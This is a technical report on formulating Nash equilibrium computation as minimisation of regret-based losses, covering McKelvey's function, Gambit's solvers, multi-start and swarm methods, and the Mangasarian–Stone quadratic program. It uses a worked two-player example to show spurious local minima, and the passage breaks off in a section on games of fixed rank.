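# Nash equilibria as global minima: optimisation formulations and their spurious local minima

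## Nash equilibria, regret, and how a local minimum can fail to be an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player in a game such that no player could do better by switching while the others keep theirs. Economists and political scientists use it as the standard notion of a stable outcome when several parties decide separately, such as competing firms setting their output. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium. His proof gives no practical method for finding one, and the search is hard in general, even with only two players.

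One way to search for a Nash equilibrium is to use numerical optimisation to minimise a function that measures how much the players could still gain by deviating. The function is zero at the equilibria and positive everywhere else. It usually also has local minima that are not equilibria, and a method that only steps downhill can get stuck in one.

### Games, strategies and regret

The definitions still in use go back to Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). A finite game has $n$ players, each with a finite list of actions (Nash called them pure strategies) and a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's actions, and it may give a single action probability 1. A profile $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ contains one mixed strategy for each player. We write $u_i(x)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff when all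 players draw their actions independently, and $x_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. A general-sum game does not have this restriction.

A two-player game is called a bimatrix game because its payoffs fit into two matrices, $R$ for the player who picks a row and $C$ for the player who picks a column. If the row player uses the mixed strategy $x$ and the column player uses $y$, their expected payoffs are $x^\top R y$ and $x^\top C y$.

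A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the others' current strategies. Because expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, a mixture can never beat the best single action in it, so comparing single actions is enough to find that highest payoff. A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium when every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Equivalently, as Nash pointed out, every action a player uses with positive probability must itself be a best response.

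The quantity on which the optimisation approach rests is a player's regret:

$$r_i(x) = \max_{z_i} u_i(z_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x).$$

Player $i$'s regret is the best payoff the player could get against the others' current strategies, minus the payoff the player actually gets. It is never negative, because the player could always keep the current strategy. It is zero exactly when that strategy is a best response, so a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero.

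Any function of the regrets $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that is never negative, and is zero exactly when all of them are, therefore has the equilibria as its global minima when viewed as a function of the profile. We call such a function a loss. The two simplest losses are the sum of regrets and the maximum regret, and Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, notes that they share the same global minimisers for this reason. Ganzfried calls the maximum "exploitability" and the sum "NashD", while Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, call the sum the Nikaido–Isoda function and give NashConv as another name.

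The maximum regret also defines approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player's regret exceeds ε, and an exact equilibrium is the case ε = 0. In a game with $n$ players, the sum of regrets lies between the maximum regret and $n$ times the maximum regret, so if one is small, the other is too. When they are not zero, the two can rank profiles differently and need not have the same local minima.

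### A minimum whose value is known beforehand

Nash's existence theorem guarantees that the losses reach zero, so their global minima are equilibria. The proof in his 1951 paper uses gains from deviating, which are closely related to regret. An action's gain is how much the player's payoff would rise by switching to it, or zero if switching would not help. Each action's gain is added to its current probability, and the result is divided by 1 plus the sum of the player's gains so that the probabilities again sum to 1. This defines a continuous map from profiles to profiles, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some profile maps to itself.

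A profile that the map leaves unchanged must be an equilibrium. Each player uses at least one action whose payoff is no higher than the player's average, so its gain is zero and the map adds nothing to its probability before dividing. For that probability to stay the same, the divisor must be 1, which means that all of the player's gains are zero.

Every finite game therefore has a profile at which the loss equals 0, so the minimum value is known in advance, which is unusual in optimisation. If a run minimising a sum of regrets stops at 0.4, it has failed, and a better profile exists. A company minimising the cost of its delivery routes cannot tell from the final cost alone whether cheaper routes exist.

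*Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games* (McKelvey and McLennan, 1996), a survey of numerical methods, advises users to check the value of a loss of this kind after the method has converged, since nobody had shown that all its minima are global. The free software package Gambit includes such a check. Its minimisation routine starts from random profiles and accepts an end point only if the maximum regret there is below a threshold, by default one ten-thousandth of the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. On request, it also prints the runs that ended at a local minimum that is not an equilibrium. Gambit's *Equilibrium computation* warns that the routine may not find an equilibrium.

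The user can therefore tell from the value of the loss that a run has failed, but not where a better profile lies or how many more starting points they will need.

### Local minima, stationary points and saddles

A profile is a local minimum of a loss if no profile close to it has a lower value, and a strict local minimum if every other profile close to it has a higher one. A spurious local minimum is one that is not an equilibrium. Since the loss is zero only at equilibria, these are the local minima with a positive value.

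Descent methods look only at slopes, so what stops them is a slightly different kind of point. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, give a definition that suits losses with kinks. Move from $x$ a small fraction $\theta$ of the way towards another profile $x'$, and take the rate at which the loss $L$ changes:

$$DL(x, x') = \lim_{\theta \downarrow 0} \frac{L((1-\theta)x + \theta x') - L(x)}{\theta}.$$

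The profile $x$ is a stationary point if this rate is zero or positive for every $x'$. The loss has kinks wherever two actions tie for best, but a one-sided rate of change is still defined there. The definition also covers the edge of the set of profiles, where some probability is 0 or 1 and can move only one way. A point there can be stationary even if the loss has a nonzero slope, provided that the downhill direction leads out of the set.

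Every local minimum is a stationary point, but some stationary points are saddles, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The slope at a saddle is zero, so the directions of decrease show up only in the curvature. Descent rarely ends exactly on a saddle, but it can become very slow near one, as Gemp and colleagues observed with stochastic gradient descent in some of their games.

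If the loss were convex in the whole profile, every local minimum would be global. Convexity means that the loss at any point on a straight line between two profiles is at most the corresponding weighted average of its values at the two ends. Suppose a convex loss had a local minimum with a value above 0. Since the loss is 0 at an equilibrium, it would start falling at once along the straight line from that point to an equilibrium, which contradicts the point's being a local minimum.

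Regret comes close to this property and misses it. If one player's strategy varies while the rest are fixed, that player's own regret is linear, because the maximum does not depend on the player's own choice. Every other player's regret is a maximum of linear functions minus a linear function, which is convex. So each regret is convex in each player's strategy taken alone. Li and Li note that it need not be convex in the strategies jointly, and for two players the sum of regrets shows where the difficulty sits:

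$$\max_i (Ry)_i + \max_j (C^\top x)_j - x^\top (R + C)\, y.$$

The first two terms are convex in $(x, y)$ together. The last one multiplies the players' probabilities with each other, giving a product that curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. This product vanishes in a zero-sum game, where $C = -R$, but normally remains in a general-sum game. Without it, the function is the maximum of $Ry$ minus the minimum of $x^\top R$, which is convex, as *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (2025) sets out.

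No other loss whose minimisers are exactly the Nash equilibria can be convex for every game either. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, so every profile on the line segment between two of them is also a minimiser. Nash gave a game in which two players receive 1 each if their choices match and −10 each if they do not. It has three equilibria: both choose the first action, both choose the second, or both toss a fair coin. If both instead choose the first action with probability 3/4, the profile lies on the segment between the first two equilibria, but it is not an equilibrium because each player would do better to always choose the first action.

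### An example game

A local minimum can fail to be an equilibrium even in a game that is easy to solve and has only one equilibrium. The following game was made for this report, and every formulation discussed later can be tried on it. Two players each choose action 1 or 2. Action 1 always pays 0. Action 2 pays 0.2 if the opponent plays 1 and 0.8 if the opponent plays 2. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

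| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.2 |
| Row plays 2 | 0.2, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Action 2 is strictly dominant because it gives a higher payoff than action 1 whatever the opponent does. Nash observed that no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy, so the only equilibrium is for both players to play action 2. Each then gets 0.8, the highest payoff in the table for either player.

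Let $a$ be the probability with which the row player uses action 2, and $b$ the same for the column player. Against $b$, action 2 pays the row player $0.2(1-b) + 0.8b = 0.2 + 0.6b$. The row player gets this with probability $a$ and nothing otherwise, so the row player's regret is $(1-a)(0.2+0.6b)$. By symmetry the column player's is $(1-b)(0.2+0.6a)$. Multiplying out and adding gives the sum of regrets:

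$$L(a,b) = 0.4 + 0.4(a+b) - 1.2ab.$$

The profiles now form a square, with $a$ and $b$ each between 0 and 1, and the loss takes these values at its corners and at one point inside:

| $a$ | $b$ | Row's regret | Column's regret | Sum | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the equilibrium |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | spurious local minimum |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.533 | saddle |
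| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | not stationary |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | not stationary |

The slope of the loss is $0.4 - 1.2b$ in $a$ and $0.4 - 1.2a$ in $b$. At $a = b = 0$ both slopes equal 0.4, and since neither probability can go below 0, any small permitted step increases the loss. This corner is therefore a strict local minimum. Because $ab$ is at most $(a+b)^2/4$, every other profile with $a + b$ below 4/3 has a loss above 0.4, the value at the corner. The corner is a 0.2-equilibrium, although it is diagonally opposite the true equilibrium in the square.

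Both slopes vanish at $a = b = 1/3$. The game is symmetric, meaning that the players face the same payoffs with their roles exchanged, and Jaillet and Farina (2026) point out in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* that in such games the two regrets coincide whenever both players use the same strategy. On the diagonal $a = b = t$, the loss is therefore twice the common regret. It equals $0.4 + 0.8t - 1.2t^2$, which peaks at $t = 1/3$. Along the line $a + b = 2/3$, which crosses the diagonal at that point, the loss is lowest there, so the point is a saddle. Any continuous path from the wrong corner to the equilibrium must cross this line, on which the loss is never below 0.533.

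Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, moves each probability at a speed equal to minus its slope. Here that gives

$$\dot a = 1.2\,(b - \tfrac13), \qquad \dot b = 1.2\,(a - \tfrac13).$$

Adding the two equations shows that $a + b$ moves away from 2/3, falling if it starts below and rising if it starts above. Subtracting them shows that the difference between $a$ and $b$ shrinks. A probability that reaches 0 or 1 and would leave the square stays at the edge, which does not change the outcome. Every run that starts with $a + b$ below 2/3 ends at the wrong corner, and these starting points form a triangle covering 2/9 of the square, about 22 per cent. In a run from $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.1$, $b$ rises at first, but $a$ falls throughout, and once $a$ drops below 1/3, $b$ falls to 0 too. Runs that start above the line $a + b = 2/3$ reach the equilibrium, and those that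 start exactly on it end at the saddle.

Minimising the loss over one player's strategy at a time does not help, even though convexity makes each step easy. If $b$ starts below 1/3, the loss is lowest at $a = 0$, and with $a$ fixed there, it is lowest at $b = 0$.

Near the corner where both players use action 1, the loss rises when a player makes a profitable move, because the move also increases the other player's regret. Suppose the row player shifts a small probability $\delta$ from action 1 to action 2. The row player's own regret falls by $0.2\delta$. But the shift makes action 2 more attractive to the column player, who is still not using it, so the column player's regret rises by $0.6\delta$. The total rises by $0.4\delta$, so descent on the sum reverses the move, even though it raised the row player's payoff and did not lower the column player's.

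If each player followed the gradient of their own payoff, they would never get stuck here. The row player's payoff is $a(0.2 + 0.6b)$, so its slope in $a$ is at least 0.2 whatever $b$ is, and the same holds for the column player. Both probabilities climb to 1 from any starting point, so the spurious local minimum comes from the formulation, not the game. Following these gradients does not work in every game, however. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, players who follow their own gradients circle around the equilibrium without settling on it. The sum of regrets is convex in that game, so it has no spurious local minimum.

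## McKelvey's function: the sum of squared gains from deviating

The sum of regrets has a kink wherever two actions tie for best, and most minimisation routines work better on a function whose slope changes smoothly. Richard McKelvey, of the California Institute of Technology, proposed such a function in *A Liapunov Function for Nash Equilibria* (1998), a working paper that others date to 1991. He wanted to turn the search for equilibria in games with any number of players into a standard minimisation problem. The term "Liapunov function" comes from the theory of differential equations, where it means a quantity that keeps falling as a system evolves, until the system comes to rest.

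### Squaring the gains

McKelvey started from the gains in Nash's existence proof. For player $i$ and action $j$,

$$g_{ij}(x) = \max\{\,u_i(j, x_{-i}) - u_i(x),\ 0\,\},$$

where $u_i(j, x_{-i})$ is the payoff player $i$ gets by playing action $j$ for certain. He squared every gain and added up the squares:

$$v(x) = \sum_i \sum_j g_{ij}(x)^2.$$

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. If every gain is zero, no single action gives a player a higher payoff than the current strategy, so no mixture does either, and the profile is an equilibrium. Conversely, at an equilibrium no action gives a higher payoff than the current strategy, so every gain is zero.

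The value of $v$ also limits the players' regrets. A player's regret is the largest of that player's gains. At least one action that the player uses has no gain, so a player with $m_i$ actions has at most $m_i - 1$ positive gains, and none of them exceeds $r_i$. Hence

$$\sum_i r_i^2 \;\le\; v \;\le\; \sum_i (m_i - 1)\, r_i^2.$$

A run that brings $v$ down to $10^{-8}$ has therefore found a profile at which no player can gain more than $10^{-4}$ by deviating. When every player has two actions, the two bounds are equal and $v$ is the sum of the squared regrets.

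The payoff differences are polynomials in the probabilities, so any kinks could come only from the maximum, and squaring removes them. The slope of $\max(z,0)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $z=0$, but its square has slope 0 for $z<0$ and $2z$ for $z>0$, and these agree at zero. The second derivative of the square still jumps there, from 0 to 2. Every equilibrium lies on such a boundary, because each action in use has the same expected payoff as the player's whole strategy, so the gain from switching to it is zero. Methods that rely on second derivatives, such as Newton's, therefore lose some of their usual justification at the points they are meant to find.

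Another drawback of $v$ is that it flattens near an equilibrium, where the gains are small and their squares much smaller. In the example game, the sum of regrets falls towards the equilibrium at a steady rate of 0.8 per unit of either player's probability, while the slope of $v$ shrinks to zero, so gradient descent on $v$ with a fixed step size takes shorter and shorter steps.

The gradient follows from the chain rule. Write $G_k$ for the sum of player $k$'s gains. The derivative with respect to the probability that player $k$ gives to action $l$ is

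$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_{kl}} = -2\,G_k\,u_k(l, x_{-k}) \;+\; 2\sum_{i \ne k}\sum_j g_{ij}\,\bigl[\,u_i(j, l, x_{-ik}) - u_i(l, x_{-k})\,\bigr],$$

where $u_i(j, l, x_{-ik})$ is player $i$'s payoff when $i$ plays $j$, $k$ plays $l$ and everyone else keeps their strategy. Since a player's probabilities must add up to 1, only the differences between these derivatives matter.

The first term makes descent shift player $k$'s probability towards actions with high payoffs for $k$, and the shift is stronger the more $k$ stands to gain. The second term measures how this shift changes the other players' gains. If a profitable shift by $k$ increases those gains enough, the second term outweighs the first and descent moves $k$'s probability away from the profitable actions. The sum of regrets contains the same conflict.

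### The example game again

In the example game, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities with which the row and column players use the dominant action 2, action 1 never offers a gain. So

$$v(a,b) = (1-a)^2(0.2+0.6b)^2 + (1-b)^2(0.2+0.6a)^2.$$

At the wrong corner, $a = b = 0$, this is $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$. The derivative in $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial a} = -2(1-a)(0.2+0.6b)^2 + 1.2\,(1-b)^2(0.2+0.6a),$$

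which at the corner equals $-0.08 + 0.24 = +0.16$. The derivative in $b$ is the same by symmetry. Neither probability can go below 0, so every small permitted step raises $v$, and the corner is still a strict local minimum.

Squaring does not help here because both regrets equal 0.2 at the corner, so it multiplies their rates of change by the same factor, $2 \times 0.2$. The column player's regret still rises three times as fast as the row player's falls. The same ratio holds for any other positive power of the regrets.

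The same starting points fail as well. The row player's regret minus the column player's is $0.8(b-a)$, and a little algebra then gives

$$v = \tfrac12 L^2 + 0.32\,(a-b)^2,$$

where $L$ is the sum of regrets. Along any line on which $a - b$ is constant, $v$ therefore rises and falls together with $L$, and the turning point is at $a+b = 2/3$ as before. Gradient flow on $v$ again carries every start below that line to the wrong corner, so the share of failures is still 2/9 of the square.

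### Dropping the constraints

Probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1, and many minimisation routines cannot handle such constraints. McKelvey and McLennan therefore also give a version for all real vectors, which charges a penalty for breaking them:

$$w(x) = v(x) + \sum_{i,j} \min(x_{ij}, 0)^2 + \sum_i \Bigl(1 - \sum_j x_{ij}\Bigr)^2.$$

Here the same payoff polynomials extend $v$ to vectors that are not probabilities. Every term of $w$ is non-negative, so $w$ is zero only at equilibria, where the constraints hold and $v$ is zero. The function $w$ is also differentiable, and any routine for unconstrained minimisation can be applied to it.

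The squared penalties do not keep a run inside the set of profiles, though. Their slope is zero at the edge of the set, so if $v$ decreases in the outward direction, a run moves slightly outside before the penalty stops it. In the example game, this puts the spurious local minimum of $w$ outside the square, at a point where each player puts about 1.04 on action 1 and −0.08 on action 2, and $w$ is about 0.065. A run that ends there has not produced a pair of strategies, although its output is easy to mistake for a slightly inaccurate pure strategy.

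### What the 1996 survey found

McKelvey and McLennan favour minimising $v$ because it can find an equilibrium from a nearby starting point. Every isolated equilibrium, meaning one with no others arbitrarily close, has a region around it from which any method that lowers $v$ at each step converges to it. The path-following methods that were standard at the time lack this property. They trace a path through the space of strategies to some equilibrium, but starting them near a particular one does not guarantee that they end there, and there can be equilibria they never reach. McKelvey and McLennan therefore recommend minimising $v$ for comparative statics, where an economist knows one equilibrium and wants to see how it moves as the payoffs change. If the change is small, the old equilibrium is a good starting point for the new game.

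The function does worse at finding a first equilibrium. McKelvey and McLennan found it generally slower than other methods and note that it sometimes needs a carefully chosen starting point. In a test with 100 random two-player games of each size, the Lemke–Howson algorithm clearly outperformed it. That algorithm moves from vertex to vertex of a polyhedron built from the two payoff matrices and always ends at an equilibrium. It works only for two players, and their survey includes no comparable test with more players.

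McKelvey also turned the function into a system of differential equations whose rest points include the equilibria. Local minima stop this system too, so it does not always converge to an equilibrium. In 1950, George Brown and John von Neumann had built a system that always converges to one, but only for two-player zero-sum games.

### Gambit's solver

McKelvey started the Gambit software, which still includes `liap`, a routine for minimising his function. From each random starting point, `liap` runs conjugate gradient descent, which combines the current slope with the previous direction to avoid undoing its earlier progress. Each run stops after at most 1,000 iterations by default. Users can also supply a file of starting points, as the comparative-statics use requires. The Python version takes one starting profile at a time and returns at most one equilibrium for each.

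Since version 16.2.0 the software has normalised the function so that multiplying all payoffs by a constant does not affect the result. Without this, payoffs ten times as large would make $v$ a hundred times as large, and the strictness of a fixed stopping value would depend on the scale of the payoffs.

The acceptance test uses the maximum regret, not $v$. In the example game, the default limit of $10^{-4}$ of the payoff gap is 0.00008, so the wrong corner, with a regret of 0.2, fails by a wide margin. If the program's verbose output shows many such points, the runs are stopping because of the game itself, not numerical error.

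The test guarantees that the regret is small, but not that the point is close to an equilibrium. Suppose action 2 paid 0.00005 instead of 0.2 against an opponent who plays action 1. The game would still have a single equilibrium, in which both players use action 2 and get 0.8 each. But the wrong corner, where both use action 1, would now have a regret of only 0.00005, which is below the limit, and nearly half of all starting points would lead there. Gambit would correctly accept it as an approximate equilibrium by its own standard, even though both players get nothing. A stricter limit would reject this point, and the default for `liap` is ten thousand times looser than Gambit's general default of $10^{-8}$.

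For games with several moves, the software can also count only deviations at one decision point at a time. The function's zeros are then "agent Nash equilibria", which include all Nash equilibria but may also include strategy profiles where a player can gain only by changing two decisions together. Since version 16.5.0, users have to request agent Nash equilibria explicitly.

Gambit's documentation contrasts `liap` with two other routines, `logit` and `gnm`, which are globally convergent, meaning that they will meet any regret limit given enough computation. Both follow a path of equilibria from an altered, easier game back to the original. `liap` is not globally convergent, so the remedy for a failed run is to start again.

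### Many starting points

Multi-start means running a local method from many starting points and keeping the runs that reach an equilibrium. An early-2000s release of Gambit already did this in its *LiapSolve* routine, which drew new random starting points until it found an equilibrium or had used up its tries, ten by default. If the starts were drawn uniformly from the square in the example game and descent followed the gradient closely, all ten tries would fail with probability about three in ten million.

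In principle, multi-start works for every finite game. The function $v$ has finitely many polynomial pieces, so it takes only finitely many values at its stationary points. Close to any equilibrium, $v$ is below the smallest positive one of these values, so a descent method that starts there can only converge to a point where $v = 0$. A random start therefore has some probability $p > 0$ of success, and the probability that $n$ independent starts all fail, $(1-p)^n$, goes to zero as $n$ grows.

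But nobody knows $p$ beforehand, and it can be tiny. Suppose $k$ copies of the example game, each with its own pair of players, form one game with $2k$ players. The function is then a sum over the pairs, so gradient flow moves each pair independently. The run reaches the equilibrium only if every pair starts on the right side of its line, which happens with probability $(7/9)^k$.

| Pairs of players | Spurious local minima | Chance that a random start succeeds | Average number of starts needed |
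|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 78% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8% | 12 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.7% | 150 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 0.0003% | 290,000 |

This game is easy to solve without minimising $v$, since every player has a dominant action. Its spurious minima are also harder to recognise from $v$ alone when most pairs have reached their equilibrium, because each remaining pair adds only 0.08 to $v$. The maximum regret stays at 0.2 as long as any pair has not, which is another reason to test it instead of $v$.

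### Evolutionary and swarm search

A single descent can get stuck. An alternative is to move a whole population of points at once, guided by comparisons of their function values. *Computing Nash equilibria through computational intelligence methods* (Pavlidis, Parsopoulos and Vrahatis, 2005) applies three such methods to McKelvey's function, none of which uses the gradient.

- Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), an evolution strategy, draws new points from a normal distribution centred on a weighted average of the best recent ones. It then reshapes the distribution so that steps like those that worked become more likely.
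- In particle swarm optimisation every point has a velocity, and random pulls draw it towards the best position it has visited and the best that any point has visited.
- Differential evolution changes a point by adding a multiple of the difference between two others, mixes the result with an existing point, and keeps whichever of the two has the lower value.

They tried CMA-ES, two particle swarms and six forms of differential evolution. To keep the strategies valid, they took absolute values and divided by their sum, but only when evaluating $v$. When they wrote the normalised points back into the population, it lost diversity and converged too early.

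The test set was six games from Gambit's library, each with several equilibria and at most ten probabilities to choose. A restart ended when the function value fell to $10^{-8}$ or the iterations ran out, typically after 1,000. The aim was to find as many different equilibria as possible in a fixed number of restarts. Plain restarts often lead back to the same equilibrium, so Pavlidis and colleagues compared them with a technique called deflection. After finding equilibria $x^1, \dots, x^m$, the search continues on

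$$F(x) = \frac{v(x)}{\prod_{k=1}^m \tanh(\lambda \lVert x - x^k \rVert)},$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in their experiments. The hyperbolic tangent is close to 0 near a known equilibrium and approaches 1 far away, so the division raises the function mostly around the points already found. The table gives the average number of different equilibria that CMA-ES found, over 30 experiments for each entry.

| Game | Equilibria | Restarts | Found with plain restarts | Found with deflection |
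|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players, 2 actions | 3 | 8 | 2.57 | 2.97 |
| 4 players, 2 actions | 5 | 10 | 3.33 | 4.27 |
| 5 players, 2 actions | 5 | 10 | 2.43 | 3.03 |
| 3 players, 2 actions | 9 | 15 | 2.70 | 7.37 |
| 3 players, 3 actions | 13 | 18 | 1.77 | 10.30 |
| 2 players, 4 actions | 15 | 20 | 5.90 | 13.93 |

CMA-ES and both particle swarms each found at least one equilibrium in all 360 experiments. Some forms of differential evolution did much worse. One that builds each new point from five randomly chosen ones averaged 0.27 equilibria in 18 plain restarts on the game with 13 equilibria. The forms that build on the best point found so far were more reliable. Deflection helped most where there were many equilibria. In the game with 13, it also reduced the number of function evaluations CMA-ES needed per equilibrium from about 7,750 to 2,300, but in the game with three, it raised that number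 from 3,300 to 8,800.

These counts are little evidence about spurious local minima, because a restart that finds no new equilibrium may have returned to a known one, become stuck or run out of iterations, and Pavlidis and colleagues do not separate the three. The games are also small enough for other methods. Turocy (2016), in *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, ran Gambit's routines on the three-player game with nine equilibria. The global Newton method, `gnm`, found seven in one run. Simplicial subdivision, a path-following method on a grid, found the same equilibrium from all five random starts.

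When a known point is an equilibrium, one deflection factor makes it harder to return to but does not remove it. Every gain is zero at an equilibrium and grows at most in proportion to the distance from it, so $v$ grows at most like the distance squared. Near that point the hyperbolic tangent grows like the distance, so the quotient still goes to zero. If the search returns to the equilibrium, it adds a second factor, which normally lifts the value there above zero.

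A single factor is enough to deflect a spurious local minimum, because $v$ is positive there and the quotient goes to infinity. If a run in the example game stops at the wrong corner, dividing $v$ by $\tanh\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ turns that corner into a peak. The new function has no local minimum in the square except the equilibrium, so the next descent must succeed. Pavlidis and colleagues used the technique only on equilibria they had found. Deflecting spurious minima as well would require nothing extra, but in larger games the division also shifts the other spurious minima, and there is no guarantee that fewer of them will remain.

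### Local searches that share information

*An Adaptive Collaborative Neurodynamic Approach to Compute Nash Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* (Chen, 2025) combines gradient flow on McKelvey's function with a particle swarm. "Neurodynamic" refers to solving an optimisation problem by running a differential equation, a line of work that includes recurrent neural networks, but this method does not train a network.

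Each local search follows the downhill slope of $v$ plus a force that pushes it back towards valid probabilities. This force grows with the time the search has spent outside the set of profiles, and if the search strays too far, the method switches off the slope of $v$. Unlike the squared penalty in $w$, the force does not fade at the edge of the set. Chen proves that the search enters the set in finite time, stays there, and then converges to the critical points of $v$. It therefore cannot end at a point like the one with a probability of −0.08. In the example game, the wrong corner is a critical point of $v$, and a single search can still end there.

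The swarm is meant to deal with this. Several searches run until each reaches a critical point. Each search records the best point it has reached, and all of them share the best point that any has reached. Each search then restarts from its old starting point plus a velocity, which is adjusted by random amounts towards these two best points.

Chen claims that the combination converges to an exact equilibrium with probability one, in any game with any number of players. The proof is short and relies on an earlier paper. It uses the fact that every critical point attracts a region of positive volume. By the argument given above for multi-start, that is enough when the starts are random and independent, but not for a swarm, whose new starting points depend on its history. If every search has ended at the same spurious minimum, the swarm is pulled only towards that minimum, and only leftover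 velocity and overshooting carry new starts elsewhere. The proof would need to show that the chance of a start landing in a region that leads to an equilibrium stays bounded away from zero, but it does not show this. Plain random restarts do have the guarantee, and adding a few to each round would extend it to the swarm.

The stopping rule is also weaker than it needs to be. The method stops when the shared best value has changed by no more than a set tolerance (0.1 in Chen's experiment) for a set number of rounds (100). This tests whether the search has stopped improving, although the minimum is known to be zero. In the example game, a step from the wrong corner to the equilibrium lowers $v$ by 0.08, which the rule would count as no change.

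Chen tried the method on one game, three-player rock-paper-scissors, using ten searches started from random numbers between −10 and 10. The strategies converged to the equilibrium in which everyone plays each action with probability 1/3. This game is an easy test because plain descent on the older loss, the sum of regrets, would reach an equilibrium from any starting profile. Each player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from two two-player games, and the three players' payoffs always add up to zero. The sum of regrets is then a sum of maxima of linear functions, which is convex.

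## The quadratic program for two-player games

McKelvey smoothed the regrets by squaring the gains. With two players, we can instead replace each maximum in the regrets with a list of linear inequalities, which avoids the squaring. Mangasarian and Stone published the resulting program in 1964. Its objective is quadratic and its constraints are linear, so any general solver for quadratic programs can be used on it. It has the same spurious local minima as the sum of regrets, but its form shows which games are easy to solve and how to search for a global minimum in the others.

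### The program and its optimum

The variables are the mixed strategies $x$ and $y$ and two extra numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\max_{x,y,\alpha,\beta}\; x^\top (R+C)\,y-\alpha-\beta \quad\text{subject to}\quad (Ry)_i\le\alpha \text{ for every row } i,\quad (C^\top x)_j\le\beta \text{ for every column } j.$$

$(Ry)_i$ is the row player's payoff from action $i$ against $y$, so $\alpha$ is at least the row player's best payoff against $y$. Similarly, $\beta$ is at least the column player's best payoff against $x$.

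*Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof that the optimum is 0 and that only equilibria attain it. The row player's payoff $x^\top Ry$ is an average of the numbers $(Ry)_i$, none of which exceeds $\alpha$, so it is at most $\alpha$. Likewise, $x^\top Cy$ is at most $\beta$, so the objective is never positive. It is 0 only if $x^\top Ry=\alpha$ and $x^\top Cy=\beta$, which means that both players get the best payoff available to them. Conversely, any equilibrium gives the value 0 if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the players' payoffs. Since every game has an equilibrium, the optimum is always 0.

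For a fixed profile, the objective is largest when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take the smallest values the constraints permit, $\max_i(Ry)_i$ and $\max_j(C^\top x)_j$. Substituting these values turns the objective into minus the sum of regrets. Because they change continuously with the profile, a profile is a local minimum of the sum of regrets exactly when it is a local maximum of the program with those values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the example game, the wrong corner, where both players use action 1, has $\alpha=\beta=0.2$ and an objective of −0.4. It is a strict local maximum in $x$ and $y$, so a solver that only increases the objective can stop there.

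As before, the corner is a trap because a profitable move by one player raises the other's regret by more than it lowers their own. This trade-off depends on the units in which the two players' payoffs are measured, whereas the equilibria do not. Multiplying all of the row player's payoffs by 4 changes no best response. In the example game it changes the loss to

$$4(1-a)(0.2+0.6b)+(1-b)(0.2+0.6a),$$

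where $a$ and $b$ are again the probabilities of action 2. Its slope in $a$ is $-0.2-3b$, which is negative everywhere, so descent raises $a$ to 1 from any starting point, and then $b$ rises to 1 as well. The spurious minimum has gone. Any factor above 3 removes it, but the factor needed varies from game to game. If action 2 paid 0.02 instead of 0.2 against an opponent who plays action 1, the factor would have to exceed 39.

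### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game $R+C=0$, so the product of $x$ and $y$ disappears and the program becomes

$$\min\;\alpha+\beta\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ry\le\alpha,\quad -R^\top x\le\beta.$$

No constraint links $x$ to $y$, so the problem splits into two linear programs. In one, the column player chooses $y$ to minimise the row player's best payoff. In the other, the row player chooses $x$ to maximise the payoff guaranteed against every column.

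Von Stengel (2002), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, shows that these two programs are duals of each other. The dual of a linear program is a second linear program built from the same numbers, with the same optimal value. The smallest $\alpha$ therefore equals the largest guaranteed payoff, which is the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. Von Neumann and Dantzig noticed this connection in the late 1940s.

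Linear programs are convex, so they have no spurious local optima. If the column player in the example game instead receives the negatives of the row player's payoffs, the sum of regrets becomes $0.2-0.2a+0.6b$. Descent from any starting point then raises $a$ and lowers $b$ until it reaches $a=1$, $b=0$, the equilibrium of the new game.

The sum of regrets can also be convex when the game is not zero-sum. Subtracting a constant from every payoff the row player gets in one column changes the best payoff against $y$ and the actual payoff by the same amount, so the regret does not change. The same holds for subtracting a constant from the column player's payoffs in one row. If such shifts turn $R+C$ into zero, the sum of regrets is convex for the original game.

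### What the rank of R + C says

Between zero-sum games and general ones lies a scale that Kannan and Theobald introduced in *Games of fixed rank*. They sort two-player games by the rank of the matrix $R+C$, which is the smallest number $r$ of terms needed to write it as

$$R+C=d_1h_1^\top+\dots+d_rh_r^\top$$

with column vectors $d_k$ and $h_k$. The troublesome part of the objective is then a sum of $r$ products, $(x^\top d_k)(h_k^\top y)$. Zero-sum games have rank 0. In a game of rank 1 there is a single product of two numbers, one set by each player.

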